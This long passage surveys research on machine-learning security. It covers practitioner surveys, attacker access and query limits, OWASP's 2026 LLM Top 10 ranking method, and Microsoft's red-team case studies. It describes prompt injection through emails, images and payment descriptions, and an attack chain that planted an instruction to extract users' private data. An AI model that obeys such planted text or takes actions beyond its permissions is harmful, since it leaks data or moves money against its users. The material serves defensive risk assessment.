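In 2022, Grosse and colleagues also tested which characteristics went along with concern. The clearest was knowledge of adversarial machine learning, measured by whether respondents had taken a lecture or intensive course on it. The 40 who had taken one gave all five real attacks higher average ratings than the other 99 did, with averages of 2.40 and 1.42 for membership inference. The two groups did not differ significantly on the made-up attack, so the first group was not simply more concerned about everything. Replies without a rating may explain part of the gap, because they seem to lower the averages and people who had never taken a course may have answered "I don't know" more often.

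Respondents who thought an attack was likely in the next 12 months worried more about poisoning and evasion. Neither having experienced a circumvention nor having a technical job made a significant difference to how concerned respondents were. Healthcare workers were no more worried about membership inference than other respondents, although they often handle sensitive records.

Respondents ticked which of seven defences their organisation used, including documentation, human review and security testing. They reported more defences if their organisation had experienced a circumvention, expected an attack or had more mature machine learning projects, meaning projects closer to production or in production for longer. The number of employees made no difference. Counting defences is a crude measure, because a written guideline adds as much to the total as a programme of security tests.

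People who had taken a course also reported more measures, an average of 3.45 compared with 2.72 for those who had not. The paper gives two different p-values for this difference. The main text gives 0.0024, which means a gap this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference, while the appendix gives 0.05, which is borderline.

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) asked 83 practitioners whether they knew of various attacks and defences, and combined the answers into an awareness score. Among respondents, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks listed, even though each came with a short explanation. The score rose with years of experience in machine learning (correlation 0.36) and was higher among people who developed their own models or tools than among those who only applied existing ones. It had no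 significant link with education, company size or working with personal data. When asked where they had learnt about the subject, 30% of respondents said at university and 73.5% said through practice.

Most of these respondents (65%) called the security of their models important or very important, but their answers had almost no relation to how much they knew. In the 2022 survey, people who knew more also worried more, but the two surveys asked different questions. Almost anyone can agree that security is important, especially in a survey about security, while rating membership inference takes some idea of how it works.

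None of these results shows that teaching people about attacks makes them worry or add defences. People may take a course because they are already worried, or because they have a security job that involves both training and defences. Grosse and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers could test the effect of teaching by offering a course to a random half of a group and comparing both halves a year later. The link between past incidents and defences is also ambiguous, because an incident may lead an organisation to introduce testing, but an organisation that tests its systems is also more likely to notice an incident.

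A course may also not be a good measure of knowledge. One person Bieringer and colleagues interviewed reported high knowledge of the subject but seemed to think that poisoning applied to neural networks in particular. Another reported none, yet correctly explained how someone could submit 100,000 images, collect the results and train a copy of the company's model. Practitioners who know the risks still struggle to evaluate their own systems, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025).

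Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, likewise found that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks. However, they surveyed only 12 professionals, whom they recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for their university's alumni. Only three of the 12 had never worked in security, so a single different answer might have changed the result. The study is therefore weak support for the 2022 survey's finding.

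### Whether researchers imagine the right attacker

Some researchers share practitioners' doubts about whether attacks are realistic. Most studies call a model robust if it still classifies a certain share of altered test examples correctly, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it is unclear how this standard applies to deployed systems. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both see the model's internals and submit inputs, which many evasion attacks require. A larger share, 34.6%, allowed the access needed for attacks that don't require seeing the internals.

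The researchers also compared how many queries outsiders could send with how many the published attacks needed. About 19% of respondents did not answer.

| Queries | Respondents whose limit is in this range | Evasion papers | Model stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
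| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Research seems to concentrate on the query ranges that are rarest in practice, but existing attacks still apply to some systems. The respondents' figures are upper limits and the papers' figures are requirements, so an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system with a higher limit. Such an attack would apply to 24.1% of respondents (the last three rows combined). Reducing the requirement to a handful of queries would raise this to about 44%.

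The poisoning research has a similar weakness. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. The researchers estimate that fewer than 11% of respondents took that much of their training data from public sources.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism about method. A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. For the logistic regression model described earlier, the gradient of the default probability p with respect to fact i is p(1 − p)wᵢ. If p is 0.2 and the weight for each extra $1,000 of savings is −0.05, the gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × −0.05 = −0.008. Declaring another $1,000 of savings therefore lowers the estimate by about 0.8 percentage points. An attacker who knows all the weights can work out which false statement helps most.

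Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics that require no calculus, such as guessing that more savings will help a loan application. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same criticism to attacks on network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see inside such a detector, and its designers did not intend for them to query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely.

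The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the victim sees only the altered input, not how the attacker found it. More importantly, if attackers don't need gradients, attacks are easier than the research suggests. *A No-Defense Defense* itself describes blind changes to network traffic that require no knowledge of the model and no queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the most successful one and repeats. The 100 phishing pages mentioned earlier, from Apruzzese and colleagues, are another example of attacks without gradients.

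An attacker who wants gradients can sometimes compute them on another model, use them to make an input, and try that input on the target. This may be easier when a company has adapted a public model, since the attacker can download the original. The criticism is therefore a good reason for researchers to study attacks that take less effort, but it doesn't justify a company dismissing evasion.

The argument from access is even weaker for language models, because attackers can get text into a model without having an account. One interviewee told Thurner and colleagues that prompt injection was a high risk for publicly accessible models and a lower one for private models, which is reasonable if attackers have to type into the model themselves. But another interviewee's team had used a language model to analyse more than 300 emails that had got past the team's spam filters, so whoever wrote those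 emails had supplied text to the model. At the imaginary bank, anyone who can send a customer one cent can do the same through the payment's description. The 2023 access figures probably miss much of this indirect access, because Grosse and colleagues did not survey people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

### The same credit model, inside and outside the bank

Suppose the imaginary bank scores loan applications with a decision tree. At first, only loan officers can use it, and applicants learn only whether they got the loan. Later the bank puts the model on a public web page, where anyone can enter an applicant's details and see the estimated probability of default.

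The web page gives attackers no new way to poison the training data. They would still have to take out loans and repay them in a misleading pattern, because the bank trains only on loans with a repayment history. Evasion becomes much easier, since a dishonest applicant can try different figures until the score is good enough. A debt collector could attempt membership inference by entering a person's details and checking whether the model is unusually accurate about them. A competitor or fraud ring would no longer need help from inside the bank to collect enough scores to copy the model.

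The figures in the next table are invented. "Access" is the chance that an attacker can get what the attack requires, and "success" is the chance that someone with this access tries and succeeds within a year. Risk is access × success × loss.

| Attack | Access, inside | Access, public | Success | Loss | Risk, inside | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 20% | 20% | 10% | $5 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
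| Evasion | 30% | 100% | 60% | $400,000 | $72,000 | $240,000 |
| Model stealing | 3% | 100% | 30% | $1 million | $9,000 | $300,000 |
| Membership inference | 3% | 100% | 5% | $4 million | $6,000 | $200,000 |

Inside the bank, poisoning is the greatest risk and the two attacks that depend on queries hardly matter. Model stealing ranks first on the public page, and poisoning ranks last. Poisoning is still as dangerous as before, so the bank would be wrong to cut its protection against poisoning just because the rank has fallen. The new order is also less certain than it appears in the table, because model stealing would drop from first place to third if the chance of a successful theft were 15% instead of 30%.

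The example keeps the success column fixed to isolate the effect of access. In reality, a public page would probably attract people who would never have bribed a loan officer, and a stolen copy would make evasion easier.

The bank could limit each visitor to 20 scores. If the tree takes 1,150 queries to copy, as the one on BigML did, a thief would need 58 accounts. That might reduce access for model stealing to 10% and its risk to $30,000. A dishonest applicant may well manage with 20 attempts, so access for evasion might fall only to 80%, leaving a risk of $192,000. Most membership inference attacks need one query per person, so the limit would not stop a debt collector who is interested in a few people. That risk would stay at $200,000 and become the highest of the four.

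The limit is also easy to remove. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing security assessments on settings that can change. If the bank later gives a price comparison site unlimited access, anyone who can send queries through that site could copy the model, and the bank would have to rank the attacks again.

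## How votes and incident records produce a ranked list of risks

Few teams can estimate the attacker's access, the chance of success and the resulting loss for every attack, so many consult a published ranking. The nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free security guidance, including a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs). The list has no legal force, but Respan, a company that sells tests for AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline.

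OWASP (2026) released the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, the latest edition of its list, in August, with contributions from hundreds of security experts. The list covers systems like the imaginary bank's chat assistant, but not its fraud model. Earlier editions, which began in 2023, relied on practitioners' votes alone, while the 2026 edition also used incident records.

### From 7,714 records to ten places

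The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of them, and the other 1,075, about 14%, had too little detail to sort.

Votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They say a quarter is still enough to move a risk by a "tier" when the votes and incident data differ widely.

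| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it means | Usual first harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | Integrity |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who should not have it | Privacy |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs | Integrity |
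| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is unsafe | Integrity |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with data or tuning to change the model's behaviour | Integrity |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use so much computing that the service fails or the bill soars | Cost |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on false output that looks credible | Inappropriate output |
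| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other text that the developer hid from them | Privacy |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search system that picks documents for the model reveals their contents or picks the wrong ones | Privacy |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it | Integrity |

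Model stealing had its own entry in 2023 and now falls under unbounded consumption, because it takes many queries.

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that all ten categories from 2025 are still on the list and that eight of them changed places. But six of the ten kept the same order relative to one another. Of the other four, excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation rose, and improper output handling fell. Supply chain and poisoning each dropped a place only because excessive agency overtook them.

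Unbounded consumption rose four places in OWASP's 2026 list and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's blog post, calls excessive agency the biggest climb. OWASP had rewritten the entry for unbounded consumption to emphasise that an attacker can trigger expensive computing at almost no cost. One request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and an agent stuck in a loop can run up the same bill without an attacker.

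Excessive agency rose even though OWASP did not particularly expand that entry, according to NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company. A broader definition therefore probably does not explain the rise. The likelier reason is that companies now give models more to do. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox may also have permission to send email.

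Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that the ranking worried him because an AI system with less freedom to act is also less able to find and fix its own security gaps. His argument is about the remedy of limiting that freedom, so agents with too many permissions may still cause as much damage as the ranking implies.

Improper output handling fell five places even though its entry now covers more, including insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, says it fell because everything above it became more urgent. He may be right, but the ranks alone aren't enough to tell, because the same fall would occur if developers had become better at checking output while the other risks stayed the same.

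### What the weights do

Suppose each risk gets a vote score and an incident score between 0 and 1, and the final score is

0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

The accounts by Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan give the weights but not the scores, so the scores below are invented.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

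A leads when the vote has 75% of the weight and incidents have 25%, but B leads when the two are weighted equally. A is 0.2 ahead on votes and 0.5 behind on incidents, so its deficit is two and a half times its lead. At 75/25, a lead in the vote outweighs a deficit in incidents up to three times as large, which keeps A ahead. B takes the lead when the vote's weight drops below about 71%, so a 70/30 split would put B first.

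Each source's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and the spread of its scores. If voters rated every risk between 0.8 and 1.0, the vote could separate two risks by at most 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Incident scores that ran from 0 to 1 could separate them by up to 0.25. The incidents would then have more influence on the order, despite having a third of the vote's weight.

### Where votes and incidents disagree

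Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The project must therefore have sorted the incidents into more than ten categories. That could have affected the result, because splitting a broad risk into several narrow ones lowers the count for each. OWASP decided against adding narrow categories to the final list, though, and put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection.

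Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. Sensitive information disclosure ranked high in both, and excessive agency also had similar rankings in both.

It is unclear how prompt injection stayed in first place. It ranked first by vote but eleventh at best by incidents. If the project had taken a weighted average of the ranks, where lower is better, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that ranked second on both would have scored 2.0 and beaten it. If disclosure ranked close to second on both, the project must have used a different method.

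The ranking may have come from averaging vote and incident scores, and prompt injection may have won the vote by a wide margin. With votes weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, prompt injection would total 0.775 if it scored 1.0 on votes and 0.1 on incidents. Disclosure, with 0.9 on incidents, would rank lower only if it scored below about 0.73 on votes.

The project's leaders may also have used their own judgement. Invicti writes that prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count, while ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final rank. If Invicti is right, the incidents influenced first place less than their 25% weight suggests.

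### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

OWASP says the count is low because defences work. Teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is possible, but the count would also be low if the risk were small. Several experts who spoke to ReversingLabs also described the problem as far from solved. Wilson said that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said that every countermeasure lowers the probability of an attack, but not to zero.

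Defences outside the model probably explain only part of the gap between these views. If an agent can't send money without approval, an injection may succeed and still do no damage. Such defences should also make incidents of excessive agency rare, but the incident record supports ranking that risk third.

Under-reporting is another possibility. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many organisations use. If someone tricks the bank's own assistant into making a payment, there may be no product to fix, and the bank has little reason to publicise the loss. Coverage of products is also incomplete. OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) criticises a company that used US government data to report a surge in SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. The data came from CVE, a public list of software flaws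 that is not guaranteed to include every published flaw. Counts from such a list may rise only because more people are submitting reports.

New laws will fill some of the gaps. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. But *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A bank that gave its assistant too many permissions might have nothing to report under the act.

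Under-reporting can explain prompt injection's low rank only if it affects prompt injection more than other risks. This is plausible because a leaked customer file is easy to recognise, while the planted text that caused the leak may be on a web page that has since changed. Many such cases could be among the 1,075 records with too little detail to classify. That is more than the 664 records each of the ten categories would have if the classified incidents were spread evenly.

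Even when someone reports an injection, the record may describe its consequence and not its cause. Suppose 40 incidents began with a prompt injection. In 25 the model leaked data, and in 15 an agent took a harmful action. If the records describe only the damage, a classifier will file 25 under sensitive information disclosure, 15 under excessive agency and none under prompt injection. This would also raise the counts for the first two categories, so their high incident ranks may be partly due to prompt injection.

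Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, along with hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. One attack can pass through all three rings, so a single incident can fit several categories, and how often prompt injection appears depends on which category the classifier picks.

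Voters may also have followed publicity. Prompt injection has been first in all three editions, and anyone who works in the field has probably seen an earlier list. The order of six of the ten risks stayed stable, which fits this explanation but could also mean that the risks had not changed much. Hallucinations are at least as famous as prompt injection, yet voters put misinformation near the bottom, perhaps because they thought of false answers as a quality problem and not a security one. In the O'Reilly survey, security professionals worried far more about staff trusting unchecked output than about prompt injection, so the result may depend on who votes and how the question is worded.

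Some contributors and sponsors also have a commercial interest in the ranking, because security companies benefit when a risk they address ranks highly. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. The new sponsors that OWASP (2026) announced in September include F5 and WitnessAI, whose chief executive stressed that security teams need controls for agents. This commercial interest is more of a concern for prompt injection, where only the vote supports the rank, than for excessive agency, where the incident records matched the vote.

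### What an incident count leaves out

The vote and the record could both be accurate, because a count of incidents ignores how severe each one is. If 300 false chatbot answers cost $1,000 each and five prompt injections cost $200,000 each, misinformation has 60 times as many incidents but causes $300,000 of damage, compared with $1 million for prompt injection. A voter who considers severity would rank prompt injection higher.

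Incident counts also don't account for how many systems are exposed. Any language model can produce a false answer, but only an agent with a payment tool can misuse that tool. If, for example, 100,000 chatbots had 500 incidents and 1,000 payment agents had 50, the rates would be 0.5% and 5%. A bank about to launch a payment agent should worry more about the 5% rate, even though the chatbots had more incidents.

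The word "incident" is ambiguous. An entry in a vulnerability database often means that a researcher found a flaw, whether or not anyone exploited it. A database of AI harm records damage, including damage without an attacker. Misinformation probably appears mostly in AI harm databases, because a false answer is rarely a specific flaw that a vendor can patch. If so, its incident rank depends heavily on how many of the 7,714 records came from each kind of database.

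Misinformation may still deserve a higher rank than seventh. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a critical flaw and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. An agent with permission to change live systems could do more damage with the same mistake. Teams that think of misinformation as a chatbot giving a wrong answer may overlook that risk.

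### Data that would settle the question

Each explanation for the low count of prompt injections predicts something different.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prevention | Attempted and successful injections at organisations with different defences | Many attempts everywhere, but far fewer successes where defences are stronger |
| Under-reporting | Confidential incident records from a random sample of organisations | A larger share of prompt injections than in public databases |
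| Filing by consequence | A second reading of the 6,639 records that notes both cause and consequence | Many prompt injections among the incidents filed as leaks or excessive agency |
| Publicity | Votes from people who have investigated incidents and people who have not, with similar jobs | A lower rank for prompt injection among those who have investigated incidents |

The second reading would take the least work, since the project already has the records. Two people could read a random sample of 300, without seeing the classifier's answers, and record every category that applies. Their disagreements would show how ambiguous the categories are, and comparing their categories with the classifier's would show how often it makes mistakes. A 5% error rate would put about 332 of the 6,639 incident records in the wrong category, enough to change the order of categories with similar counts.

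Data on prevention would be the hardest to get. Organisations would have to count attempts in the same way, and those with strong defences probably also detect more of them. A randomised trial of a defence at similar organisations would be more convincing, but few companies would agree to go without the defence.

### The separate list for agents

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which includes risks such as an attacker changing an agent's goal. OWASP (2025) released the list in December 2025 after more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers and other experts. The list's order seems to be based on expert judgement, because Wilson said the 2026 LLM list was the first for which the project had enough incident data to influence the ranking.

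The LLM list covers models that are part of an application, and the agentic list covers models that act on their own, with tools and memory. Many incidents fit both descriptions. If the bank's assistant reads a planted instruction and sends money, the model is part of the bank's app and also an agent with a payment tool. OWASP recommends reading both lists, but their ranks are not comparable, because the LLM ranking reflects votes and incidents, while the agentic ranking seems to reflect only what experts thought in 2025.

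Teams also need to note which edition of the list they are using. The code LLM06 means excessive agency in the 2025 list and unbounded consumption in the 2026 list. A bank that looked up a 2025 finding in the 2026 list could cap its computing bill when the problem was an assistant with permission to send money.

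## How harmful output is ranked against privacy and security failures

The financial technology firm that feared an "inappropriate recommendation" could not choose that as an answer. The eleven options that Siva Kumar and colleagues read out were all attacks, such as poisoning or model stealing, while an inappropriate recommendation is a result. The firm spoke of the "integrity" of its system, and the researchers reported its comment under poisoning, with Tay as the likely reason for its concern. They had also limited the study to failures that a malicious attacker causes. If the firm's model recommended a risky fund to pensioners because its training data contained few pensioners, customers could lose as much money as they would after an attack, but the 2020 ranking would not have covered that failure.

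Whether an output is harmful also depends on who receives it, and on local law and the language used. A tip about a volatile investment may suit a professional trader but ruin someone in debt, whereas an account number that appears in a stranger's chat is a leak whoever the stranger is. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another participant had asked a model whether long phone use damages eyesight, and got a harsh, sarcastic warning in English but reassurance in Chinese.

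Inappropriate output may also fall outside the security team's job. The software company Red Hat rates security flaws in the AI models it supplies on a scale from low to critical, but does not count harmful content as a vulnerability. OWASP's 2026 list includes misinformation but has no separate entry for offensive content.

### How Microsoft describes both kinds of failure

Microsoft's AI red team tests for security flaws and harmful content together. By October 2024 it had covered more than 100 products in over 80 operations, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team describes each failure in five parts:

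- System: the model or application that the team is testing
- Actor: the person the team imitates, such as a scammer or an ordinary user
- Technique: the steps that bring about the failure
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the failure possible
- Impact: the harm that follows

For example, a scammer (actor) might email a hidden instruction (technique) to someone whose AI assistant summarises messages (system). The model can't reliably tell instructions from data (weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link, which could steal data or install malware (impact).

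A conventional threat model starts with an attacker, but a user who means no harm can also cause harmful output. The team instead starts with what the system can do and where people will use it, picks the harms that could result, and then looks for ways to cause them. The same language model needs much more scrutiny when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail.

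| System | Actor | What the team did | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Put malicious instructions on a picture | Help with illegal activities |
| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Assured the model that nobody would come to harm, and gave it persuasion tactics | Victims lose money or have their identity stolen |
| Chatbot | Distressed user | Played people who were grieving or thinking of self-harm | Damage to the user's mental health |
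| Image generator | Average user | Asked for pictures of secretaries and bosses without stating their gender | Gender stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Uploaded a specially made video file | Access to internal systems |

Two of the five cases involve no attacker, and only the video application had a conventional security flaw. The five parts can describe all of the cases, but the terms sometimes fit badly because the team takes them from catalogues of attacks. For example, the entry for the distressed user lists "defense evasion" as a tactic, though a person in distress is not trying to evade anything.

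The attacks were mostly simple. The image model usually refused a forbidden request typed in the text box but often complied when the instructions were written on the picture. The video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which let an attacker make the server send requests to internal resources. The application's owners updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A team that tested only the model's answers would have missed this flaw.

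In another operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal functions. It then planted an instruction that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Someone who reviewed only the first step might have dismissed it as odd but harmless. The team chose these cases to illustrate its lessons, so they do not show how common such failures are.

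Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to look mainly for conventional vulnerabilities and evasion. In 2021 it still concentrated on application security, but its operations have increasingly looked for harmful content since then. The workload changed because the team moved to testing new products after Microsoft began releasing chat assistants, so the change is not evidence that harmful content does more damage than security flaws.

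### Failures that happen once in a hundred tries

The likelihood and impact of inappropriate output are hard to estimate. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a prompt produces something harmful, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it happened or whether everyone would call the result harmful. They consider most traditional security flaws easier to reproduce, explain and rate.

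That contrast is weaker for security flaws in language models. Staff who handle reports from outside researchers often cannot tell whether a report is wrong or the problem "just happens about once every hundred times", according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. If a failure has probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

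1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try has a 1% chance of producing a failure (p = 0.01), a tester who tries 50 times has a 39% chance of seeing one, and so will probably miss it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 tries. Yet an assistant that has 10,000 such conversations a day would fail in about 100 of them.

Bias is harder still to measure, because a single picture of a male boss is not a failure. Microsoft's team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. If 35 of 50 pictures showed a male boss, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, so the generator would clearly favour men, but by an uncertain amount. More pictures can't determine what the rate should be, so someone must also decide whether the target is, for example, half or the share of actual bosses who are men.

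Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone extracts it on purpose. This seems right for an insult or bad medical advice, since someone who deliberately provoked the model knew what to expect. It is less convincing for weapon-making instructions, because the danger comes from the person who wants them. A team that investigates only attacks will miss the accidental cases, as most of the research does.

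### Testers find what they look for

Employers can narrow a red team's work until it finds very little. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China, recruited through social networks and referrals, who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the 17 had less than a year of experience. The study excluded people whose testing did not concern harm to users, so it covers harmful content better than security.

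Some participants worked from lists of forbidden words. One tested a social media company's AI that writes comments under users' posts. The four people on his team each had a separate set of keywords and discussed nothing beyond those keywords. Another participant received 4,000 to 5,000 terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled, then wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. This method misses harmful output that contains none of the listed words, such as dangerous medical advice in polite language.

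Testing also came late. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win, to "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on." Another team paused the sensors behind a weather prediction system, and the defenders could not fix the flaw. Furious managers ordered the testers to stop. Managers therefore do not necessarily respond better to conventional security flaws like this one than to harmful content.

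Regulation can also lead companies to aim low. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least". Elsewhere, a manager told testers to avoid published attacks because the engineers would already have fixed those, but an old attack may still work if nobody checks.

The keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation, and companies elsewhere may use different methods. Late testing is probably more widespread. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also criticises AI companies for testing products only after building them, though it is an argument, not a survey. Ren and colleagues did find exceptions, such as a therapy chatbot company that arranged for a counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress.

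Researchers outside companies also narrow the scope of red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming, including 15 PhD students and only three people from industry. In its review of earlier work, the paper argues that red teaming tends to cover harms that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

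The interviews give this claim some support. One participant tested models against the EU's AI Act, and others took up the subject after seeing users share ways round ChatGPT's restrictions. Another mostly chose prompts about illegal activities, which they called "most important and most straightforward", over those about fake news on celebrities. Severity and ease of judgement are different reasons to choose a prompt, but here both favoured the same ones. The interviews cannot show how often ease decides the choice when the two conflict.

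Nineteen of the 22 worked on single messages rather than longer conversations, although Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English. Ten reused other people's prompts, and usually the definitions of harm that came with them. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

The choice of prompts can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model fails on 2% of a test's 900 prompts about crime and 10% of its 100 prompts about company policies. The testers will report 18 failures about crime and 10 about policies, although the model is five times as likely to fail on a policy prompt. Comparing rates instead of counts would fix this, but only for harms the test covers.

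### One programme or two

*AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats safety and security as parts of the same evaluation. CISA wants evaluators to build on the methods that software testers have developed over more than four decades. Specialists who work apart tend to miss things. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a review of published work in which conventional red teams covered more stages of an attack than AI red teams did, but no conventional team exploited an AI component. Companies publish few of their tests, so actual practice may be better. Still, a team of prompt writers would overlook a flaw like the outdated video tool.

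One argument for two programmes is that prompt-based testing and conventional red teaming need different expertise and test environments, and that neither can replace the other. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, makes this argument in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains why with the example of a message that may change on its way to the recipient. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal random noise. But an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a chatbot that stays polite in 10,000 conversations with ordinary customers may still become abusive when a determined user tries to make it so.

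This is a good argument for hiring two kinds of specialist, but they can still work in one programme. Majumdar and colleagues propose mixed teams in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field assess the real-world impact.

A more serious worry is that security would crowd out everything else in a joint programme. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* rates security flaws up to "critical" but only marks content problems as in or out of scope, so content problems have no place in a combined list sorted by severity. A separate scale for content would help. Microsoft's filter already grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm from "safe" to "high", according to *Content filter severity levels*. But the filter grades the text, not its consequences, so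 a politely worded false statement about a customer's legal rights could be rated safe.

Google asks people to report harmful content separately from security flaws, through a feedback function in the product, because this records details its safety staff need to diagnose the problem, such as the user context and model version, according to *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). But an outsider may not know which kind of problem they have found, and companies draw the line in different places. Google's reward programme excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by the security damage it can do. A company with two reporting channels therefore needs someone who can move reports between them.

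Fixes can also conflict, as Qi and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Lin and colleagues write that making a model more transparent helps developers debug it but may reveal weaknesses to attackers, and that training it to resist attacks may make it less accurate or fair for ordinary users. If the teams run separate programmes, each could undo the other's work without noticing. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) suggests including security threat models in a broader safety assessment, which would at least let teams consider such conflicts together.

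The stronger case is for planning and testing for harmful output together with privacy and security failures, while measuring their severity separately. Microsoft works roughly this way, with one red team and two classifications. None of these sources compares the results of companies that run joint programmes with those of companies that run separate ones, so the case rests on reasoning and on Microsoft's account of its own work.

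### Three failures in one morning

An online shop's support assistant that can look up orders might call one customer an idiot, promise another a refund within 90 days when the limit is 30, and show a third someone else's order, including the name and address. The shop could use Microsoft's classification and respond as follows.

| Failure | Microsoft's classification | Who takes charge | How soon |
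|---|---|---|---|
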